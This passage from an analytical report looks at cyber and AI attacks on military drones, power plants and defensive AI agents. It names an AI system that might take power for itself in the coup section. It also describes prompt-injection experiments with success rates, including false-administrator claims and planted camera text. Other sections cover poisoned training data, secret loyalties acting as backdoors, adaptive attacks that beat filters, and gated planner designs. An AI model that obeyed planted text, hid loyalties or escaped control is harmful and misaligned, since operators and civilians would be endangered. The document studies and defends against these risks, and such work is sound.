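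An agent would help an attacker most at a well-defended plant. An attacker who can log in with a default password doesn't need to trick an AI model. But if the plant has good passwords and a well-separated network, and its agent reads messages from contractors, those messages may be the easiest way in. An agent can also make up for an attacker's lack of knowledge about the plant. The builders of Stuxnet had to work out which settings would damage the centrifuges, while an agent with the plant's manual might figure them out from a general request.

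An attacker would have less control over an agent than over malware, because the agent may ignore the planted text, check another meter or ask a person. The text also stays in the records, where investigators can find it. A stolen login is probably still more dependable for a saboteur who needs several things to happen at an exact time.

Leaving daily control to an agent could also make recovery harder. Ukraine's engineers could restore power because they knew how to work the switches by hand, and staff who rely on an agent may lose that skill.

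### What governments advise

Twenty-six days before the Polish attacks, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance, co-written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out four principles for operators. They should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a plant needs it, set up rules and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

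Some of its detailed advice is stricter than those principles suggest. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. It recommends sending data out of the plant's network for an AI system to analyse, without giving that system a permanent connection back in. In the example of the base, an agent set up this way could read the false work order and recommend opening the breaker, but could not open the breaker itself.

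That is probably the document's most effective advice, but it rules out most of what an operator would want from an agent in control. For systems that do control equipment, CISA and its partners recommend a person in the loop, safe limits, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and that staff may lose their manual skills. They list prompt injection among the risks and refer operators to general measures such as secure development and testing.

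The guidance is voluntary and reflects a time when plants typically used language models for office work and simpler predictive models near the machinery. Testing of newer agents is only beginning. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed that can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, but gave no results.

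### The Army's defensive agents

Through a pilot programme called Project Griffin, the US Army is looking for agents that protect its networks by reading data from its many network sensors and automatically acting against intruders. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, or perhaps in future by themselves.

Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defences, told companies in August 2026 that the agents could make matters worse: "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

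The worry is reasonable because a defensive agent has to read material that attackers write. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in records of simulated attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to assess them, with 120 hostile records in each test condition. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to label an attack harmless, but false claims to be a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time. Marking the records as untrusted data cut that rate to 15%.

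The model was easier to mislead when it wrote summaries. Text that imitated the end of a record and a finished verdict distorted 96% of summaries, and 38% when the model could answer only in a fixed format. The summaries often left the attack out or played it down, so a supervisor looking for false "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and it could not act on the network. An agent that can act adds another danger, because an intruder might manipulate this defensive software into disconnecting the Army's own computers.

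The Army is asking for a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, a way to undo commands, a complete record of what the agents do, and adjustable thresholds for how confident an agent must be before it acts. The undo function could reconnect a computer, but it couldn't make up for the hours a unit spent without it. The stop switch helps when an agent does something visibly wrong, but not when it fails to report an intrusion. A confidence threshold may not help much either, since planted text can make a model confident in the wrong answer.

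## What follows when a hacked weapon strikes?

On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone exploded near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. *Romania dispatch* (Coca-Constantinescu, 2026) reports that Ukraine confirmed the drone was its own and said Russian jamming had knocked it off course. If that is right, Russia disrupted the drone's signals without taking control of it, and an armed weapon still ended up in the port of a country that was not fighting.

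### How a compromise turns into harm

An attacker has to hijack a weapon to aim it reliably at a chosen target, but can cause other kinds of harm without taking control of it.

| Harm | Least the attacker has to do | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on some wrong target | Denial or deception | A drone loses its position or accepts a false one |
| A strike on a target the attacker chose | Usually hijacking | An intruder sends valid commands from the control station |
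| Fire on the weapon's own side | Deception | The recognition model labels friendly vehicles as hostile |
| A fleet that fails when needed | Denial | A shared flaw stops every machine at once |
| A false picture passed to commanders | Deception | False sensor data hides or invents an enemy |

If poisoned training data leads a drone's model to classify its own army's trucks as enemy trucks, the drone attacks them even though it is working normally. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, counts such friendly fire among the catastrophic results of data poisoning. The army would probably suspect an accident first, because friendly fire also happens without hackers, as it did with the US Patriot batteries in 2003.

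An attacker may not have to hack every drone to put a fleet out of action. After one drone attacks its own side, a careful commander might ground all the others that run the same software until engineers find the flaw. Grounding 1,000 drones for two weeks would mean losing 14,000 drone-days of use. Saltini adds that an attack on the AI that manages supplies could leave troops short at a critical moment, even though their weapons still work.

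Falsified data can cause a wrong strike by a weapon that nobody has tampered with. If altered drone footage makes a school look like a command post, an artillery crew may fire at it. Altered footage can also hide a real threat, as in Saltini's example of drone imagery changed to disguise an enemy's mobile missile launcher. Investigators who examined the gun or missile afterwards would find nothing wrong with it, because the evidence would be in the data that commanders used hours earlier.

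### Who sent it there?

A government hit by a drone has to find out who launched it, who or what sent it to that spot, and whether anyone meant it to go there.

Suppose the government considers two explanations equally likely. Either the state that launched the drone attacked deliberately, or someone else's interference misdirected it. Investigators then find evidence, such as a navigation log that shows a false position, which turns up in 80% of misdirections but only 20% of deliberate attacks. The chance of misdirection becomes

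(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

That result depends on the evidence being hard to fake. A state that attacks deliberately would like to blame someone else's jamming and may be able to plant a false log. The table shows 100 such incidents, half of them deliberate. In its last row, attackers plant the evidence in half the cases where it would otherwise be missing.

| | Evidence of misdirection | No such evidence |
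|---|---|---|
| 50 misdirected drones | 40 | 10 |
| 50 deliberate attacks, nothing faked | 10 | 40 |
| 50 deliberate attacks, some evidence faked | 30 | 20 |

With faking, the evidence appears in 70 incidents, of which only 40 are real misdirections, so the chance that an incident with this evidence was a misdirection falls from 80% to 57%. If the evidence appeared equally often after deliberate attacks and misdirections, that chance would be 50%, the same as without any evidence.

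Evidence helps only if it arrives before a government decides whether to retaliate. If the government retaliated at once in all 100 cases, in 50 of them it would punish a state that had not chosen to attack. If it waited, and retaliated only when it found no sign of misdirection, it would make that mistake in 10 cases. But it would also leave 10 deliberate attacks unanswered, or 30 if attackers faked signs of misdirection.

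The starting suspicion matters as much as the evidence. If a government in a crisis started out thinking there was only a 10% chance of misdirection, the same unfaked evidence would raise that to just 31%, and most leaders would still believe they were under attack.

This kind of dispute has already happened. On 29 May, a week before the explosion in Constanța, a drone carrying explosives hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and put a 14-year-old boy and a 53-year-old woman in hospital. Romania and NATO's military headquarters identified the drone as Russian. According to Coca-Constantinescu, Vladimir Putin suggested that it might be Ukrainian and pointed to the drones that had strayed into the Baltic states. A state can therefore use real cases of misdirection as an excuse even when no one has interfered with the drone in question.

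False explanations can also spread faster than true ones. After a Ukrainian strike on Russia in spring 2026, Russian state media and social networks claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukraine's drones. BECID's *Hot Report April 2026* (2026) says the claim succeeded partly because it spread before verified information could. In May, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Latvia of planning to let Ukraine attack from its territory and threatened the Baltic states with retaliation, according to Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace*.

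### Would anyone have time to check?

Armed forces want machines that react faster than people. The worry is that two forces with such machines could fight each other before anyone on either side understood why.

Suppose two fleets of armed drones patrol opposite sides of a strait, each programmed to return fire within two seconds. If an intruder made one drone shoot, the fleets could exchange 15 volleys in the next 30 seconds, and the officers in charge might still be trying to find out who fired. The intruder would need to control only one drone for one shot, because both fleets would then return fire as designed.

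Stock markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push a leading US share index down by about 9% at its lowest point, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The slide in one important contract ended after the Chicago exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Hostile armies have no comparable authority that can impose a pause on both sides.

But weapons move more slowly than trades. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs half an hour to reach a target 50 km away, which is long enough for a phone call. A fleet also eventually runs out of ammunition. The argument is stronger for machines that already face each other at close range than for long-range strikes that an owner can still call off.

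Leaders have little time to respond to a nuclear warning, even when people make every decision. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and some of that time goes to detecting it and confirming the warning. Saltini notes that nuclear states hesitate to put AI into critical parts of their command systems, but argues that AI elsewhere could still affect those parts. Intelligence and surveillance software may feed information into them, and an attacker who corrupts that software could make an ordinary movement look like preparation for a strike.

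Saltini also describes two less direct dangers. A state that believes it can blind its opponent might be tempted to strike first. If hacking crippled a state's networked conventional forces, that state might consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort to restore deterrence.

These sequences are possibilities, not forecasts. Each requires several things to go wrong, and Saltini cites no case in which an attacker has set one off. Two past false alarms are somewhat reassuring about the false-warning route. In November 1979, a training scenario got into live US warning computers, which displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

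The check worked in 1979 because the sensors did not depend on the faulty display. A hacker would have to falsify both the display and the sensor readings to get the same false warning accepted. That becomes easier if one AI program combines the readings from every sensor, because the officers might then be checking the program's output against other output from the same program.

### States have held back so far

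The drones and missiles that have landed in NATO countries are the best available evidence of how governments respond to a strike of uncertain origin. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine cases in 2025 and at least 15 more by 21 May 2026. The Baltic governments did not respond to any of them with force against Russia or Ukraine. Romania had recorded more than two dozen incursions since 2022 when a strike injured people in Galați. It then closed a Russian consulate, and NATO did not even treat the strike as grounds for formal consultations under Article 4 of its treaty.

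NATO has also endured much worse. EconoTimes' *NATO Should Not Wait for Consensus to Counter Russian Attacks* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Russian drones killed more than 30 civilians on merchant ships in Romanian waters and in Bulgaria's economic zone. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reports that two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland on 20 November. Poland's prime minister called this a likely provocation, timed to coincide with European military exercises there. NATO sent more fighter jets and counter-drone systems to the Black Sea, but its foreign ministers then met in Brussels and failed to agree on anything stronger.

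A single stray drone is unlikely to start a war between NATO and Russia, at least while people make the decisions and have days to make them. Each side also knows the other has nuclear weapons. It would be risky to expect the same restraint from two smaller rivals, or from automated defences programmed to shoot back.

Some people think the restraint is dangerous. Torie Taussig of the Atlantic Council argues that Russian attacks will keep intensifying until Russia faces consequences, according to EconoTimes. Experts and diplomats quoted in Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) make a similar case. The events of the autumn fit their view, but the rise in Baltic incidents is poor evidence for it, because most of those drones were Ukrainian and strayed during attacks on Russian ports.

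Taussig worries mostly about leaving deliberate attacks unanswered, while Germany and others who have urged caution worry mostly about escalation. A state that can misdirect other people's weapons benefits from this disagreement, because every unclear case strengthens the argument for waiting.

### When the attacker is already inside

A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might not need to hack an automated force, because they may already have authorized access to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

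Their argument starts from rulers' dependence on other people. Soldiers can refuse to attack, as members of a Soviet special unit did in August 1991 when coup plotters wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. Recruiting helpers is also risky. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs 20 helpers has about a 12% chance of staying secret, compared with 73% for one that needs three. Machines that obey whoever holds the controls would remove the need for most of those people.

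Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Developers could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later serve the plotters. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and hacking. A secret loyalty would be hard to find because it is a kind of backdoor.

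*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing army or build a private one, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Only the first requires control of a state's weapons, so securing those weapons would not rule out the other two.

The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. This looks closer for hacking than for ground combat, since a model has found flaws in classified US systems within hours. The scenario also assumes that the machines can hold a country without much human help, but today's drones need people to arm, launch and repair them. A plotter who seized a fleet of these drones would have a frightening weapon for a few days, but would soon need technicians.

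Another criticism is that the AI might not stay obedient. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, with few people left to keep it in check. A system with its own goals could then take power for itself. That would be worse for the plotters but not for everyone else, who would lose control either way.

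An outside hacker would find a coup harder than an insider would. Blowing up a fuel depot takes minutes, but to hold a capital, a hacker would have to keep control of the weapons for weeks while their owners tried to cut off access. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, which would also prevent one disloyal developer from controlling the whole force.

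### Who answers in law?

International lawyers distinguish a state's responsibility, which may require it to pay reparations, from a person's criminal guilt. SIPRI (2022) treats these as the two main ways to hold people to account for autonomous weapons, and notes that the policy debate had included little discussion of how they would work in practice.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) argues that a state that fields a weapon has a weak case for denying responsibility when it malfunctions, because the law of war always holds states responsible for their own weapons. Hijacking is a harder case because someone else has chosen the target. The state could plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations. It can't use that defence if it helped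 cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

A state that left a default password on its control station would have little chance of avoiding responsibility by arguing that its weapon was hacked. A state whose well-tested weapon was hacked through a previously unknown flaw would have a better chance, though its victims could reply that anyone who fields armed autonomous machines accepts the risk of hacking. Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes. Some would hold a state responsible for every unlawful strike, while others would excuse it if it had taken reasonable precautions.

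**The state that interfered.** Schmitt and Klonowska conclude in Just Security that Russia violated the sovereignty of the Baltic states if its signals sent Ukrainian drones there. They hold that this would be true even if Russia didn't intend it, and even though the drones belonged to Ukraine. Coca-Constantinescu is less certain about the similar case of Constanța, and writes that the law of armed conflict has no settled answer when one side's interference sends the other's weapon into a neutral country.

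Intent matters more for the more serious accusation, that Russia used force against the Baltic states. The UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, and Schmitt and Klonowska read that word as requiring some purpose. Under that reading, an accident would not count, but ignoring a known risk might. Other lawyers think intent is irrelevant because the Charter doesn't mention it.

This affects whether a victim may strike back. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, allows armed self-defence only against the gravest uses of force, and Schmitt and Klonowska think the Baltic incidents fall short of that. The United States holds that any use of force can justify armed self-defence. A government could therefore have a legal right to retaliate for the damaged oil tanks under the American reading but not under the court's.

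*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that a state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises a weapon's use. Convicting that commander of a war crime is much harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty mind, and a commander deceived by a hacker did not intend the result. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* describes a serious accountability gap here. Both can be right, because a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no one committed a crime by launching it. A commander who knew that an intruder was in the network and launched anyway would be easier to prosecute.

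The International Committee of the Red Cross does not count designing or producing weapons as taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian engineer therefore keeps legal protection from attack, even if the weapon could not work without the engineer's software. Whether victims could sue the weapon's maker over a flaw caused by carelessness depends mostly on national law and the maker's contracts.

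A military hacker who turns an enemy's weapon on civilians breaks the law of war, and the hacker's state is responsible. Sabotaging the weapon is not unlawful in itself. Civilians also join hacking campaigns, and Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of its creation in 2022. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance, a hack counts as direct participation only if it causes harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.

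Someone who hijacks a drone and steers it into a barracks meets that test. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue that a hacker who launches an autonomous AI system and walks away may not meet it, because the software makes the later decisions. One objection is that the guidance covers people who lay mines, although a mine explodes long after they have left. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine-layer decides in advance what the device will do, while a hacker may give an AI system only a broad goal. On that reading, a hacker who chose one drone and one target could lawfully be attacked, while one who told an AI agent to cripple the enemy's whole fleet might keep the same protection as a worker in an arms factory.

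## Which defences work, and which are required?

Each defence protects only part of the control loop, and most add weight, delay or work. For example, a drone that checks the signature on every command can still follow a false satellite signal, and a drone that navigates without satellites can still misidentify a tractor as a tank. Governments' rules so far mostly require armed forces to guard against hacking without specifying how.

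### Signed commands and updates

To sign a command, the control station uses a secret key to compute a short string of numbers from it, called the signature. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the command. An attacker with a powerful transmitter but no secret key therefore cannot give the drone orders. Each command also needs a number that the drone accepts only once. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to turn back and broadcast it again the next day.

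The public key only checks signatures, so an enemy who takes it from a wreck can't use it to forge commands. Some simpler systems use the same secret for signing and checking. If a whole fleet shares that secret, an enemy who captures one drone may be able to command the rest.

Signatures don't prevent jamming, and they don't stop an intruder in the control station, because the station will sign whatever the intruder orders. The main burden is managing the keys, but on a slow radio link the length of the signature matters too. An Ed25519 signature, a common type, is 64 bytes and takes about 0.2 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second. A signature from the shortest standard version of ML-DSA, which should withstand quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes and takes about 8 seconds. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a security design for robots that use language models, warns that the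 extra length may matter on links like this.

Signed updates stop an enemy from loading its own firmware over the air, unless it can tamper with the code before the developer signs it. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had added a backdoor to an update for network software from the US company SolarWinds. The company then signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

A genuine update can also do damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike took millions of computers offline (Albon, 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*). An armed force can limit both risks by updating a few drones first and waiting before it updates the rest. This would reveal a crash, but not a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared, and the rest of the fleet keeps the flaw that the update repairs during the wait.

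### Encrypted onboard computers

Encryption would have made it much harder to read the storage of the Russian drone that came down in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption takes little computing time on a modern processor, but storing the key safely is difficult because the drone needs it to decrypt its own software at startup. If the key is in ordinary storage beside the data, investigators can recover both.

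A tamper-resistant chip can hold the key more safely. Alternatively, the launch crew can load the key into working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. But if the computer restarts in flight, the drone can't read its own software and will probably crash.

Encryption hides the target list and the model's parameters, but the enemy can still watch what the drones attack. Some adversarial patterns also work on models the attacker has never seen, as the umbrella tests on commercial drones showed.

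### Checking one sensor against another

An inertial sensor can expose a false satellite position, but not one that drifts slowly from the true position if the software keeps correcting the inertial estimate to match it. A safer design keeps a second estimate that the software never corrects with satellite data.

That second estimate becomes less accurate with distance. If the drone's heading is wrong by an angle θ, then after flying a distance L its estimate is off to the side by about

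L × tan θ

A one-degree error amounts to 0.9 km after 50 km and about 10 km after 600 km. The alarm has to tolerate errors of this size, so on a long flight a patient spoofer could push the drone up to 10 km off course without triggering it.

A drone can correct its position error by matching the ground below it to stored pictures. If it finds a match every 50 km, a spoofer can mislead it by less than a kilometre. Matching is difficult over open sea, in fog or after heavy snow. It also requires a camera and stored terrain images, which may reveal the route to whoever recovers the wreck.

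Using several kinds of sensor makes recognition software harder to deceive, because paint that fools an ordinary camera may not hide an engine's heat. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If an enemy can fool each of two sensors in 20% of cases, and the two fail independently, the enemy succeeds in 4% of cases when it must fool both, but in 36% when fooling either one is enough.

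| Rule for striking | Enemy hides a real target | Enemy provokes a false strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must recognise a target | 36% | 4% |
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 36% |

The stricter rule protects civilians and friendly troops but makes real targets easier to hide. In practice the two sensors' failures won't be fully independent, since a heated decoy may fool both at once. If one learned model combines their feeds, a flaw in that model may also undo the benefit of using two sensors.

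Each extra sensor provides another check, but it also gives attackers another target. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that an attacker can use false laser signals to impair a laser range sensor's detection of obstacles. On a cheap drone, the added weight and power use may be a stronger objection to extra sensors.

### Varied software and vetted training data

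Mixing software designs across a fleet limits the damage from a shared flaw, but only if the designs fail in different ways. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. People working separately can make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes could become more likely if one AI model writes every version.

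Vetting training data is slow. If a person needs five seconds to check each picture, 100,000 pictures take about 139 hours. The check should catch wrong labels, but it may miss subtle alterations, and it can't find a backdoor in a public model the developers started from.

The delay conflicts with one of the main attractions of small onboard models, which is that they can be retrained quickly. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), the Swedish company Scaleout Systems can use fresh sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. Checking 100,000 new pictures by hand in one working day would take about 18 people. Testing each retrained model on a fixed set of trusted pictures would be faster and would show whether the model had become worse overall, but it would probably miss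 a backdoor.

### Software with a mathematical proof

Testing can't cover every input to a program. A single 64-bit message has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 585 years. Formal methods replace these trials with a proof that covers all the values at once. Engineers write an exact specification of what the program may do, then prove that

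every possible behaviour of the code is a behaviour that the specification allows.

DARPA tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2016. Albon reports that the programme ended with demonstrations on a small quadcopter and then, in 2017, on Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird.

The helicopter's mission computer used seL4, a small operating-system core that divides a computer into compartments. Australian researchers had proved in 2009 that its code matched its specification. Later proofs showed that a program in one compartment can't read or change another's memory unless the designers have allowed it. Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure, but the engineers arranged the software so that the flight controls didn't share a compartment with anything an intruder was likely to reach.

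In the best-documented test, the red team had six weeks and far more access than a real enemy could expect. It started with control of the compartment that ran the camera software, as if it had already broken in, but failed to get out of that compartment or disturb the flight. Darren Cofer, whose company's predecessor was a HACMS contractor, said the project had eliminated important security weaknesses "from embedded systems in real aircraft".

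A red team's failure is normally weak evidence that a system is secure, because a better team might have succeeded. Here the proof independently explains the failure, at least for attacks on the walls between compartments. The proof doesn't cover jamming, false satellite signals, stolen keys, a faulty processor, or dangerous behaviour that the specification allows.

The proof for seL4 is about 200,000 lines long and covers roughly 8,700 lines of code. At that ratio, the F-35's 20 million lines would need about 460 million lines of proof. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should make this much less work, but for now it makes sense to use proofs on small programs that protect everything else.

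Cost isn't the obstacle for a learned recognition model. Engineers can prove that a program carries out the model's arithmetic correctly, but nobody can write an exact specification of which arrangements of pixels are a tank, so there is nothing to prove the model's answers against. What they can sometimes prove is narrower:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel

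Some defences guarantee that a model's label for one particular picture will stay the same if an attacker changes the picture by less than a small, fixed amount. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that uses a patch, or the next picture the camera takes. A language-model planner poses the same problem, since no formula defines the right plan for every situation.

Adoption has been slow even where proofs work, and only a few of the tools have reached military programmes. Albon reported on a demonstration day at DARPA's headquarters where Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office responsible for these tools, said the Pentagon had learned to repair flaws only after an attack, at a cost of billions of dollars. She called its attitude "learned helplessness".

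### Why filters and training leave gaps

A filter helps by blocking some hostile text before a language model reads it, and training helps by teaching the model to ignore such text. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests with a fixed set of attacks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed planted instructions in 18% of trials, while Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, followed them in 83%.

An attacker can keep changing the wording of an attack. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. The attacker can rehearse on a public model, or on a copy from a captured machine, instead of on the battlefield, where each attempt might get someone killed. They can then use only the wording that worked in rehearsal.

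Many published tests leave out attacks designed around the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 2026 robot experiments fit this pattern. Dorzhiev's filter, for example, stopped every attack with a known wording but missed some disguised ones.

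Better filters can't fully solve the problem, because harmful text may look ordinary, like the sign that falsely described a roof as safe. Feng and colleagues add that checking language doesn't establish whether an action is physically safe. They recommend checking the action separately and using hardware that can block it.

### A planner without the final say

Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker already controls the planner, and ask what the robot could still prevent. In their example, a hospital robot has orders to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Its camera picks up a notice with instructions to send deliveries to Station 103 because Station 101 has supposedly closed, and the planner changes the route. A program that checks for collisions and excessive speed finds nothing wrong because the new route is safe, but nobody authorised a delivery to Station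 103.

AuthGuard-R therefore uses two gates. Before the robot starts, the operator signs a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, areas, limits and deadline. The planner then proposes one action at a time. The first gate compares the action with the signed mission, and the second checks whether it is physically safe:

execute = authorised AND safe

The first gate is ordinary software with fixed rules, so persuasive text has no effect on it. It also tracks where each piece of information came from. The planner can use text from the camera to identify a blocked corridor, but not to change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

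The researchers first wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions. The safety gate alone let all 11 through, while the two gates together stopped them all and accepted seven legitimate actions. They then planted instructions in the material that two language models read, such as camera text and audio transcripts.

| Planner | Planted instructions | Planner followed them | Gate blocked the result |
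|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed set | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a second model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed set | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a second model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Haiku was weak against one kind of instruction, which its overall rate doesn't show. In the fixed set, it followed all ten instructions to swap one object for another, but only one of the other 50. The equivalent for a weapon would be striking the wrong vehicle in the right place.

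The gate blocked all 109 unauthorised actions, but this result mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since it rejects any action outside the signed list, whoever proposed it. A failure in an early run is more informative. The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they forgot to include that condition in the signed mission. The gate therefore accepted an unauthorised return, and it rejected the same action once they had added the condition.

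There is little evidence about how often the gate wrongly rejects legitimate actions. It accepted all seven in the test, but a gate that wrongly rejected 35% of legitimate actions would still do that about 5% of the time. The researchers also haven't yet tested the system in a full robot simulator or on a real machine. Their security proofs assume that the gate's code is correct, which nobody has proved, but the prototype is only about 1,800 lines, so a proof like the one for the seL4 microkernel looks feasible.

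A signed mission for a strike drone might list an area, some types of target, a deadline and a maximum number of shots. The first gate would then reject planted text claiming that headquarters had moved the target to another town. This improves on a planner trained to refuse harmful requests, because the gate checks who gave the order and doesn't have to determine whether it is harmful.

Deception within the mission's limits would still work. If the mission allows attacks on troop carriers and the recognition model labels a bus as a troop carrier, the gate receives the wrong label and approves the strike. A narrower mission, such as one vehicle on one road, gives an attacker fewer opportunities for this, but it takes the operator longer to prepare and the drone has to abort more often when the situation changes.

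### A boundary on the map

Sweden has tested an armed drone with a simpler limit of this kind. In January 2026 a small drone from BAE Systems Bofors's ALMA project, running Scaleout's software, flew over a snow-covered test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and attacked it with explosives. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people had defined the mission and pressed the start button, and that a pilot stood by but never intervened. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

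The strike was widely reported in September, but it was a technology demonstration and doesn't show that any army has fielded the system. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the hit. The drone also stayed connected throughout, so the test shows little about how it would behave under jamming.

A geographic boundary has an advantage over better target recognition because it can work even when the model is completely wrong. If a separate program keeps a drone inside its assigned area, a backdoor in the drone's targeting software can't make it attack a hospital 10 km outside that area. This protection is lost if the targeting model also controls whether the boundary is enforced.

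The boundary check is also only as accurate as the drone's position estimate. If the permitted area is 5 km wide and a spoofer shifts the reported position by 10 km, the drone can be entirely outside the area while its log shows it inside. An inertial check with a tolerance of 10 km wouldn't catch this, so a small permitted area needs frequent terrain matches or another independent source of position. AuthGuard-R has the same weakness. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot in Room 103 whose software reports Room 101.

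Some physical limits don't depend on position. A drone with fuel for 20 km can't reach a city 50 km away, whoever controls it, and a mechanical timer can disarm a warhead after a set number of minutes. These limits reduce the weapon's range or the time it can wait for a target, so armies won't want them on every drone.

### Safeguards that an enemy can use

An army wants to be able to recall a weapon that has gone wrong, but the receiver for the recall signal is another way in. The risk is smaller if that receiver can do only one thing. Before launch, the control station can choose a secret random number k and store only

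h = H(k)

in the drone. H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. To recall the drone, the station broadcasts k. The drone calculates H(k) and aborts if the answer equals h. An enemy who captures the drone finds only h, and an enemy who steals k can abort that mission but can't choose a new target. An intruder who copies every code from the control station, however, could call off a whole offensive.

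Jamming may also block a genuine recall, so designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses its link. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jamming cuts the link to 60 of them, and 2% of missions turn out after launch to be mistakes.

| Without a link, the drone | Sound missions lost | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts | About 59 | 0 |
| Continues | 0 | 1.2 on average |

Whether the drones continue should probably depend on the mission, and the operator could specify this in the signed instructions. Most commanders would let them continue against an isolated ammunition depot, but one mistaken strike over a city may be worse than losing all 59 missions.

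The same trade-off appears whenever a machine stops because something looks wrong. Steinberg and Gal exploited it in a household robot by using false warnings. AuthGuard-R also rejects an action when a signature, clock or record fails, so an attacker who can cause such errors can keep the robot idle. Chepuri and Srivastava reduce the harm by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position, but say their design doesn't prevent denial of service.

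It would help to control an armed drone's firing separately from its flight. Doubt about a target should block the shot but still let the drone fly home. An enemy who causes that doubt then spoils one mission instead of capturing the drone. An army should also investigate a sudden rise in aborted missions, which could be the first sign that someone has learned how to trigger them.

Human approval is a weaker check if the operator sees the same data as the machine. An intruder who makes a school look like a command post on the drone's video has also falsified the evidence that the operator will use. AuthGuard-R can require two or more approvals for a dangerous action. Two people who each independently catch half of all false requests will together catch three-quarters, but they may catch none if both see the same convincing forgery.

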